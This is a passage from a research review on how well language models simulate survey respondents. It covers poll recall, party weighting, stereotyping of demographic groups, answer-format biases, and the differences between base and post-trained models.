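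But the models were better at predicting how groups differ than at predicting the overall level of support. Suppose a model predicts that 62% of the country and 70% of women support a policy, but the true national figure is 50%. Adding the model's 8-point gap to the true figure gives 58% for women. When Bang and colleagues made this correction, the best model's worth rose from 27 to 116, and eight of the eleven models reached at least 40. The true national figure contains no information about how groups differ, so the improvement over 15 must come from what the models had learned about those differences.

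These polls took place after training, so the models could not have recalled these gaps. They may have recalled similar gaps from earlier polls, and some of the groups were partisan, which makes their differences the easiest to guess. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that models can use what they learned about groups to predict results that were not in their training data.

### Asking models to recite the results

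A more direct test for recall is to ask a model for the published figures. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) reports that models declined such requests. This is weak evidence against recall, because a model may have learned a rough figure it cannot quote, and post-training may have trained it to decline when unsure.

The models' errors are more informative about whether they are recalling polls. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer as 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey. The model had 34% of them disagreeing that vaccines are safe, when 4% actually did. The survey's results were already public, so the model may have learned them, but it did not use them here.

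Doudkin, who has a commercial interest in simulated survey panels, tried to rule out recall by testing models on figures that nobody had published. The Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, asks people about events in their lives, such as marrying or visiting an emergency room. Doudkin calculated the answers for three narrow groups, each defined by gender, age, region and education. Repeating the national figures for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points. Two models answering as members of the groups had an average error of 7.65 points, even with the better of two ways of asking.

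That seems to support the recall explanation, because the models did no better than a published table when the correct answers were not in one. But a follow-up with 30 more groups is evidence against it. For a typical answer option, the differences the models predicted between groups had correlations of 0.79 and 0.86 with the real differences, although the predicted overall levels were off by more than 4 points. Doudkin chose groups that differed widely, which raises the correlations, and the questions were about circumstances rather than opinions. Still, the result resembles that of Bang and colleagues, in that the models reproduced some differences between groups that they could not have copied from a table of those groups.

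### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections held after a model's training might be a good test of recall, because their results could not have been in the training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a forecast of 14 Senate races that the firm finalized five weeks before the vote. For each state, GPT-6 Sol estimated how 1,000 simulated people would vote. The table compares the forecast with polling averages from the same day.

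| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

With only 14 races, this is a small difference. But a forecast nearly as good as the polls is not strong evidence that the model understood the voters, because most people vote for the same party every time. Suppose a state voted 52% to 48% for the Republicans in 2024, and in the next election 95% of each party's voters stay loyal and the rest switch parties. The Republican share will be 0.95 × 52% + 0.05 × 48% = 51.8%. Someone who knew nothing about the new candidates could repeat the 2024 result and be off by only 0.2 points.

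Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 results, so the forecast started with most of this information. Predicting what has changed since then is a harder test. The forecast leaned more Republican than the polls did, as one would expect if it was still tied too closely to 2024. The simulated voters were also least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, groups with weaker party loyalties or no recent vote to go by. They got the direction of most differences between groups right but underestimated their size.

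*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of the same year's House elections, made a larger error in the other direction. It predicted a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Its simulated voters had biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. Simulated voters with only demographic facts had been less favourable to the Democrats, so the extra detail moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far. The sizes of the two errors are not directly comparable, because Verasight checked its forecast against early results and this study used polls. Still, errors in opposite directions suggest that a simulation's design can matter more than what the model remembers about past elections.

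### How far party goes

GPT-3's vote predictions depended more on party than on any other fact, though the other facts helped too. Later models also respond strongly to party. Huang and Lee gave three models each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. Moving party from the end of the list to the beginning made two of the models noticeably better at predicting people's confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety. Only the order changed, so those two models apparently gave party more weight when it came first.

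Giving more weight to party can make a model's estimates less accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated opinions on whether vaccines are safe, its average error was 1.62 steps on a five-step scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. The model seems to have treated the Republican label as a much stronger sign of distrust in vaccines than it was.

Huang and Lee also compared the models with an ordered logit, a standard regression for answers on an ordered scale, using the same six facts. They scored both with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The regression scored 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on government oversight, while the models scored between 0.14 and 0.43. In four of the six comparisons the model did worse than the regression, and in the other two the difference could be chance. *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) likewise found that Random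 Forests, a common machine-learning method, were slightly more accurate than language models when trained on larger surveys.

The statistical models had one advantage in these comparisons, because they learned from other people's real answers to the same question. A new question has no such answers. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, therefore measured how much data a statistical model needs to match a language model. In a long-running American study of household finances, the statistical model needed considerable data for some economic variables and much less for others.

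Bang and colleagues tested how well the weekly polls could be predicted without a language model. They trained a statistical model on the wording of other questions and people's real answers, then had it predict the answers to new questions. Its predictions of a group's answers were worth 22 respondents, compared with 149 when it could also use Claude Fable 5.2's predictions. Both versions were given the national result. A language model therefore adds a good deal of information that a simple program cannot work out from related survey results.

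### The limit on what demographics can predict

A simulator that has only a person's age, sex, race and education cannot predict most of that person's opinions, however much it knows about groups. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy, which is a large gap for an opinion poll. A simulator that knows these figures and a person's group can guess that person's view correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Group membership explains 4% of the variation in people's answers. If the figures were 95% and 5%, as they might be for a vote by party, it would explain 81%.

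In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analyzed ten datasets in which people judged texts, for example by rating how toxic a comment was or how polite an email was. Facts about the person explained at most 10.6% of the variation in these judgments. Facts that included political attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how people voted in the 2012 presidential election.

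Hu and Collier then tested several models on 21 questions from the 2012 ANES. The models did better on questions where a regression on the facts in the backstory explained more of the variation in answers. One of the best, a 70-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2, captured about 81% of the variation that the regression explained, and no model beat the regression. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, even the best models could make hardly any use of the backstory. These models are old, and a better one could in principle find combinations of facts that a simple regression misses, but no model can recover differences between people that are unrelated to anything in the prompt.

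This helps explain why Peng and colleagues found such low correlations for individuals, and why Verasight's errors were largest on personal experiences. It does not limit how well a model can match a whole group. In the example, a perfect simulator would answer "support" for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, which matches both groups exactly even though it would often be wrong about individuals.

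### Lettered options and evenly split groups

Many studies give a model a question with lettered options and read its probabilities for "A", "B" and so on. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models this way on 25 questions from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. All of the models tended to choose "A", whatever answer it stood for. The same model could seem to represent mostly men or mostly women depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex.

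To remove this effect, the researchers averaged the results over many orderings of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal shares to every option on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but were generally no closer to those of the real population. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

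A model that splits its answers almost evenly can appear to match a group by accident. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two answers on every question. One group splits 55% to 45% and another splits 90% to 10%. The total variation distance from the model's answers is 0.05 for the first group and 0.40 for the second, so the model appears to represent the first group much better, although its answers reflect no information about either.

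Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and poor at reflecting people over 65 and widowed people. In those surveys, the best-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers, and the worst-matched groups had the least evenly spread. These matches may therefore be little evidence of whose writing the models had learned from.

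A model's tendency to choose "A" is a serious problem for studies of which group the model resembles when it has no backstory. It is less of a problem for silicon sampling, where the backstory changes but the format stays the same. The tendency cannot explain why GPT-3's predicted votes changed so much with the backstory, but it can still hide or distort real differences between groups.

Grief-Albert and colleagues used open-ended answers, which avoid the problem because the model doesn't choose between letters. Asking for percentages also helps. Bang and colleagues did this with most of their models, but for the three smallest they used the probabilities of the answer letters, averaged over two orderings of the options. These models were worth only 1.3 to 3.9 respondents, less than a guess that gives every option an equal share. Correcting for their overconfidence and for the low probabilities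 they gave to options such as "don't know" raised this to between 6 and 7. The models themselves had not changed, so the original scores understated how much information they contained.

Questions that allow several answers can hide even more. In Doudkin's main comparison, simulated people could tick as many answers as applied, but 66 of the 128 options were never chosen. One was a visit to an emergency room, which 22% of real people reported but nobody simulated by two of the five models did. When Doudkin asked the same models how likely each person was to choose each option, none of the 128 was at zero. Morris and Leff found a similar gap, including one option that 40% of real people chose and the model never did.

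### How much of the match is left?

Party and past vote are enough to explain most of the match on votes and presidential approval, so success on those questions is weak evidence that a model represents a group well. Format explains much of the apparent match between base models given no backstory and groups with evenly split opinions. Recall of survey results probably explains a large part of Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on the General Social Survey, and perhaps some of the accuracy on questions that pollsters often repeat.

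None of them explains why the best model was still about as accurate as a poll of 28 people on questions that appeared only once, or why most of the models could predict differences between groups in polls taken after their training. Still, the models' accuracy is modest. A poll of 28 people is typically off by about 9 points on an evenly divided question, and many of the models predicted specific groups' answers no better than the national average did, unless they had the real national result.

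A model that recalls from a poll that 58% of women support a bill has still learned something true about women's opinions, but it cannot infer from that figure alone what women think of a different bill. If it has learned from dozens of polls that Democrats favour stricter gun laws than Republicans do, it can predict how the parties will divide over a gun law that nobody has polled. It could also have learned this pattern from what Democrats and Republicans write about guns. Results on the new polls cannot show which source a model used, because those polls mostly cover politics, where both polling and partisan writing are plentiful.

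## Are models repeating stereotypes about groups?

When a prompt uses a label such as "a blind person" or "a White man", the model may draw more on what outsiders have written about the group than on what its members have written. This may be because people seldom state their race, age or sex before giving an opinion, whereas outsiders have to name a group to write about it.

Suppose the members of a small group write 1,000 posts and name the group in 20 of them, while outsiders write 100,000 posts and name it in 80. Outsiders rarely mention the group, but they wrote 80 of the 100 posts that name it. A model that learned from those 100 posts which opinions go with the group's name would mostly have learned what outsiders think.

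If models are repeating stereotypes, simulated groups should differ from each other more than real groups do, as in the earlier example where outsiders overstated the gap between two communities. Simulated members of the same group should also be too alike, because people tend to generalise more about groups they don't belong to. The errors should be largest for members who don't fit their group's reputation.

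### Members' own answers and outsiders' imitations

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested the explanation directly. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, a combination of race and gender, age, or disability. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

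Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Others covered political topics, such as immigration and health care, on which an existing survey suggested the groups differ. In a third set, used only for race and gender, participants had to judge whether messages were toxic or to reword a text more positively.

Four chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions 100 times for each identity. The researchers removed the words that named the identity, then matched each model answer with the most similar answer by a member and the most similar imitation by an outsider. They tested which match was closer on average, and repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity.

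On the question about life in America, the models' answers for a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 18 combinations for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Because the six measures describe the same answers, the 24 combinations are not separate experiments.

Of the 48 combinations from the political questions, the outsiders were significantly closer in 32 for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The pattern did not appear on toxicity and rewording, where the identity hardly changed the answers.

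Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, while others do, and that outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This fits the explanation well, because the explanation depends on who uses the label, not on whether the group faces prejudice. It fits the political questions less well. The label "White" is the same in both kinds of question, so outsiders' use of it cannot by itself explain why the pattern was so much weaker on politics.

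Members and outsiders also often gave similar answers, and then it matters little which of them a model resembles. Their answers differed most clearly for identities such as Black people and Black women, but the models resembled outsiders most consistently for other identities.

The models exaggerated the differences between identities, as the explanation predicts, but even more than the outsiders' imitations did. A model that only reproduced what outsiders write would exaggerate no more than they do, so something else must have added to the exaggeration.

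### Too little variety

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the points. When describing what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. A real participant described using both "he" and "they", a complication that the models' answers left out.

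Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, did not solve the problem. At 1.4, its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures, and it began to write nonsense.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the way models learn, which they say rewards the more likely text at the expense of everything else, but this is doubtful as a description of pretraining. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose 70% of a group's texts continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities equal the real shares, so pretraining should preserve variety that the model can detect. Text by outsiders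 who describe everyone in a group the same way could reduce that variety, and so could later training.

### An earlier measure of caricature

Before that study, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to detect caricature without interviewing anyone in *CoMPosT*. They define a caricature as a portrayal that sets its subject apart from others and exaggerates the features that distinguish it. Their method tests for these two properties in turn.

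A simple classifier first tries to tell GPT-4's answers as, for example, a Hispanic person from its answers as just "a person". If it can, the researchers then check whether the answers are more about the identity or more about the topic. They find the words that distinguish text about the identity from text about the topic, and use them to build a scale between the two. With s for a text's average position on that scale, the score is:

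exaggeration = (s(identity and topic) − s(topic only)) ÷ (s(identity only) − s(topic only))

The "topic only" text is what GPT-4 writes on the topic as an unspecified person, and the "identity only" text is what it writes as the simulated person without a topic. If these texts score 0.1 and 0.5, and the simulated person's text on the topic scores 0.3, the exaggeration is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. An exaggeration of 1 would mean that the topic made no difference to the text's position on the scale.

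Cheng and colleagues tested simulations of 15 identities in forum posts and interviews. Simulations of non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people were among the most exaggerated in both. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a non-binary person, for instance, it focused on identity issues. Simulations of Black people were also among the most exaggerated in the forum posts, as were those of 80-year-olds in the interviews. Simulations of men and women had low exaggeration scores.

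Broad topics such as health also produced more caricature than specific ones, and contentious survey questions produced about as much as the specific topics. A specific question may give the model something to write about besides the group label. If so, stereotypes should be a smaller problem in surveys than in open-ended writing.

The score can miss stereotypes. Posts by simulated women scored low, although one praised a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier, a stereotype that did not appear in the simulated men's posts. The method also does not compare simulated posts with what real members write, so it cannot show whether a group really does mention its identity more often than others. Cheng and colleagues note that a difference between groups is not in itself a caricature.

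### People who defy expectation

Black Republicans are a good test of the prediction about unusual members, because most Black Americans vote for Democrats. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished draft, compares simulated and real answers to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. It concludes that models are much worse at simulating less common groups, but its figures for those groups come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

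| Group | Real respondents | Average error (points) | Policies with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White ones, which does not support the draft's conclusion. But the model predicted the wrong majority for Black Republicans on half the questions. Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. An error of 27 points reverses a 60% majority by lowering it to 33%, but still leaves a 90% majority at 63%. With only 121 real respondents, some of the survey's own majorities are uncertain too.

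The errors by party are better evidence that the model exaggerated the differences between parties. Its error was 17.6 points for Democrats and 29.5 for Republicans, but only 10.3 for everyone together. Much of the error must have cancelled out between the parties, as it would if the model made Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative. Every model in the draft's comparison, not just GPT-3.5, had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats.

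Shor and colleagues also changed the order of the facts in the prompt. They used GPT-3.5 to simulate 200 people, with the facts in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%, and the range was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 policies. A fixed stereotype of each group would not produce such swings, since reordering the facts does not change the group.

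The swings exaggerate the variation because they compare the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation across the orders was between 1.3 and 4 points, and some of that may be randomness in the model's output. If each of 200 simulated people had an independent 30% chance of supporting a policy, the share in support would vary with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points even if the prompts never changed.

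### Answers that follow the profile too closely

*Answering the persona, not the person* found exaggeration even when the prompt contained much more than a group label. The study simulated 14,000 people in 28 countries who had taken part in the European Social Survey. Each prompt listed 31 facts about a real respondent: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 statements about their values, such as how much they cared about tradition or equal treatment. Two models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

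The researchers used a regression to predict both the real and the simulated answers from the 31 facts. To compare them on one scale, they calculated how much variation the facts explained, as a share of all the variation among real people:

explained variation = R² × (variance of the answers ÷ variance of the real answers)

R² is the share of a set of answers' own variance that the regression predicts.

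| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation not explained by it | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share of the explained part due to country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Share due to circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Share due to personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The profile explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. On whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, the profile explained more variation in both models' answers than the total variation among real people. Political interest was an exception, because the two models answered "quite interested" for 80% and 89% of the people they simulated, compared with 33% of real respondents who chose that answer.

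The models relied most on facts about a person that resembled the question. A person's view of equal treatment accounted for 14% of the explained variation in real people's answers about whether the government should reduce income differences, compared with 48% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-5-mini. Country mattered most for real people. The prompts always listed a person's values last, just before the question, which may have increased the influence of those values.

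Repeatedly asking GPT-5-mini the same question about the same person did not restore the missing variety. Its answers varied between runs only 12% as much as real people's answers varied after accounting for their profiles. When the researchers removed the three most influential facts for each question, about half of the variation tied to the profile disappeared, and the model gave more weight to the remaining facts.

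As the stereotype explanation predicts, the simulated differences were too large, people with the same profile were too alike, and the models would do badly on anyone who cares about equality but opposes redistribution. But the prompts described individuals by their own stated values, so the models did not need outsiders' descriptions of any group. They could have produced the same results by applying a sensible rule too consistently, such as "people who value equality support redistribution". Exaggeration and lack of variety are therefore weak evidence that a model learned from outsiders. Comparisons with outsiders' actual answers, like the one by Wang and colleagues, are more informative.

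### Labels, names and dialect

Another way to test the explanation is to indicate the same group with names instead of a label. Labels often come from outsiders, while a person's name often appears next to text that person wrote. If outsiders' text is the problem, names should bring a model's answers closer to the members' own.

Wang and colleagues tried using names instead of identity labels for Black and White men and women, with two names for each group, such as Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. For Black men and women, the names often moved the models' answers closer to those of real members, but didn't close the gap. There were exceptions, such as Black men simulated by Llama 2. Names helped less for White people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because the instructions also changed. The prompts with labels instructed the model to speak from the perspective of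 the identity, while those with names instructed it to speak exactly like that person.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared names with labels in five open models, keeping the forms of instruction the same. When the models described themselves as members of various groups, names led to fewer stereotyped words than labels did, such as "resilience" for Black people and "heritage" for people who are not White. When an English prompt told one model to think of a Hispanic person, nearly 99% of its self-descriptions were not in English. This problem nearly disappeared when the prompt used names instead.

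It is less clear whether names also improve the match with opinions. Lutz and colleagues conclude that they do, but their best model's results don't show this. On 100 Pew questions, the Wasserstein distance between that model's answers and the real ones averaged 0.14 with names in every form of the prompt. With labels, it was 0.14 in two of the forms and 0.12 when the prompt presented the person's race and gender as answers in an interview. Random answers scored 0.25.

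The same model matched the opinions of Black people best and those of White people worst. Stereotyped language and inaccurate approximations of a group's opinions are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

Names may reduce stereotypes simply because the model doesn't infer the group from them. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified at most about a third of users with typical Black names as Black. When a prompt had no sign of race, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 assumed that nearly every user was White. A model that doesn't recognize a user's group avoids caricaturing that group but also can't simulate it. Names don't always fail in this way. In the Ultimatum Game, the titles "Mr." and "Ms." were enough to produce a 40-point gender gap.

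Names chosen to indicate a demographic group can carry unintended information. Lutz and colleagues chose the surname "Jeanbaptiste" to indicate a Black American, but a model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

How explicit a cue is matters in other tasks too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on advice and writing tasks, with 24 combinations of task and characteristic. When users stated their own age, gender or race, the models' responses differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. When the users' names appeared in the background instructions, responses differed significantly in only one. When the cue came from real earlier conversations, they differed in nine, and another cue revealed exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

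These results fit the idea that a label has an effect beyond identifying the group. But Weeber and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation than text written by outsiders, which is that a model may take a user's statement about race or age as a request to use that information.

Dialect should be the best test, because most text in a dialect comes from people who speak it. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues drew attention to differences between explicit and implicit signs of race, including African American English. Tonneau and colleagues later compared several signs of race. In six of nine combinations of model and task, dialect and most of the other signs gave opposite results about which race the model favoured. A researcher who relied on a single sign would have reached the opposite conclusion from most signs in 32% of cases.

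But those models were advising users, so the comparison doesn't show which sign brings a model closest to a group's opinions. A more direct test would be to simulate the same survey respondents using labels, names and dialect in turn, and compare the answers with the real ones.

### When a stereotype is partly right

A stereotype can also make a simulation more accurate, because some stereotypes exaggerate a real difference. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that doubles the gap by predicting 70% and 30% is off by 10 points for each group, as is a model that ignores the difference and predicts 50% for both. So if a model gets the overall level of support right, exaggerating the difference is more accurate than ignoring it as long as the simulated gap is less than twice the real one.

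In the European study, the profile explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation as it should have. Variance grows with the square of a difference, so the models' differences were about 1.5 to 1.8 times too large. By the same reasoning, the models would still have done better than by ignoring the profile, but only if their differences had followed the same pattern as the real ones. They didn't, because the models gave too much weight to values and too little to country.

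People misjudge groups too. Ahler and Sood reported in 2018 that Americans have mistaken ideas about who belongs to each party. Blatz and Mercier (2018), cited by Shor and colleagues, found that political opponents overestimate how extreme each other's views are. If such mistakes are common in the training text, a model that repeats them has predicted the text correctly. The error comes from treating the text as evidence of what the group thinks, and better prediction would not necessarily correct it. This does not explain everything that Wang and colleagues found, because their models exaggerated more than the outsiders did.

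The extra exaggeration may come from post-training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave some of the least varied answers in that study, and the researchers thought OpenAI's post-training was the likely reason. They also tested Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to check whether the problems depended on such training, and it had the same problems. But it is not a base model, because its developer had trained it on example replies. The developer had removed the replies that moralised, but the model could have picked up the same habits from the remaining replies. *Answering the persona, not the person* also treats post-training as a possible cause that its experiments cannot confirm, since both of its models had been post-trained.

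## Why do base models and chat assistants give different results?

Researchers can study the effects of post-training directly by comparing a base model with the chat assistant its developer made from it. These comparisons also help explain why studies of the same question reach opposite conclusions. Some studies used base models and others used assistants, and they collected answers in different ways.

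### Whose opinions models resembled in 2023

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without a backstory and read the probabilities of the answer letters. To score how closely a model's answer shares matched people's, they divided the Wasserstein distance between the two by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so identical shares would score 1. Here are some of the scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a post-trained one.

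| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model matched every group's opinions less closely than the base model did, but the decline was twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. It also matched richer people better than poorer ones, while the base model did the opposite. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 99%. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a level of agreement that no large group of people reaches.

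The people who rated replies for OpenAI may have caused part of the shift. In a paper on an earlier model, OpenAI described its raters as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its commercial models. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training doesn't always cause this shift.

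Base models may score higher partly because their answers happen to match those of evenly split groups, an effect Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's small base model ada had the highest score for every group in the comparisons by ideology and income. Yet ada was the only model whose answers did not generally move closer to a group's when the prompt named that group. Its high scores therefore probably had little to do with knowledge of groups.

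### The same prompt before and after post-training

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Four of the researchers also co-wrote *Out of One, Many*. Each of the 450 prompts described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, and stopped where that person's opinion should begin. GPT-4o then classified what the models wrote next.

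With identical prompts, the base models moralised in about 1% of their replies and the post-trained models in about 40%. The post-trained models also spoke as an AI assistant in two-thirds of their replies, which the base models almost never did. Telling them not to editorialise or answer as an AI reduced this to just under a quarter, but also made them refuse more often.

Even with that instruction, the post-trained models gave an opinion consistent with the prompt only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. The gap was widest when the simulated person disliked the group. A third of the prompts described such a person, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative. Only 9% of the post-trained models' replies were negative, so a researcher who used them to study prejudice would greatly underestimate it.

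The topic made a large difference. When Lyman and colleagues asked about political parties, base and post-trained models were almost equally consistent. When they asked for opinions on cargo shorts, the post-trained models did slightly better. Two careful studies could therefore disagree about the effect of post-training only because one asked about race and the other about fashion.

The team also repeated the Brigham Young test in which simulated partisans list four words about each party, this time with backstories from 1,322 people. Refusals almost disappeared. The base models' lists were more negative than the human ones, and the post-trained models' lists were more positive. Real people used harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models reproduced that difference, but it was much smaller in the post-trained models' lists. But the post-trained models were closer to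 people in how often they mentioned social groups. They also usually stopped after four words, while most of the base models kept writing.

### Better imitators and better estimators

Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating emulation and estimation as the same task. They tested three pairs of open models on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

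For emulation, the base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. For estimation, all models stated a percentage for each answer option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.271.

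| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in every pair and for every group, but by this measure they barely beat equal shares. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, beating equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their errors usually fell close to the right answer on the scale. The post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs, though neither small Olmo model beat equal shares on that task. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142. Asking a strong assistant for an estimate is therefore the better option for someone who only needs a group's answer shares.

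The contrast is clearer in the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups in each of the 15 pairs, in both the real and the emulated answers, and then compared the order and size of these distances.

| | Correlation with the real order, base | Correlation, post-trained | Size relative to the real distances, base | Size, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
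| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

All three base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, and all three post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models' advantage in ordering the groups correctly is less certain, since it nearly disappeared for the largest pair of models. Four of the six groups are also political, so a model could get much of the order right just by placing them from left to right.

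The base models may compress the differences even more than these figures show. Each model wrote 100 answers per question and group, and about 80 of each base model's answers were usable. Two samples of 80 from identical groups would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance, which makes groups look further apart than they are. Extreme compression would also fit Robbani's finding that the base model Mistral-7B hardly changed its answers when the prompt named a different group.

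The different prompts could explain part of the contrast, because an instruction to answer as a person with one attribute may encourage a typical answer. But when no group was given, the researchers instructed the assistants to reflect the full range of American opinion, and they still did much worse than the base models. For Olmo 3 32B, the error was 0.253 before post-training and 0.429 after. The post-trained models' answers also shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' did, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to make them more varied.

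### Stating the shares and sampling from them

The assistants' estimates suggest that they have information about groups that their simulated answers fail to convey. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap and measure it as follows:

gap = (error when writing out 30 answers ÷ error when stating percentages) − 1

The gap was 21% for GPT-4 and ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus, which stated percentages most accurately. Some of the gap is chance error from using only 30 draws, and this may explain most of GPT-3.5's gap. All of the models were post-trained, so the study can't show whether post-training caused the gap.

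The stated percentages were not very accurate either. On two of the study's three sets of questions, GPT-4's average error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people paid to guess the same groups' answers. Meister and colleagues note that people are poor at guessing the other party's opinions, so doing better than them is weak evidence of accuracy.

Post-training can also make estimates less accurate. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and decisions. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of post-training. It makes models follow instructions better, which helps, but it also makes their predictions less spread out, which hurts when people's answers vary widely.

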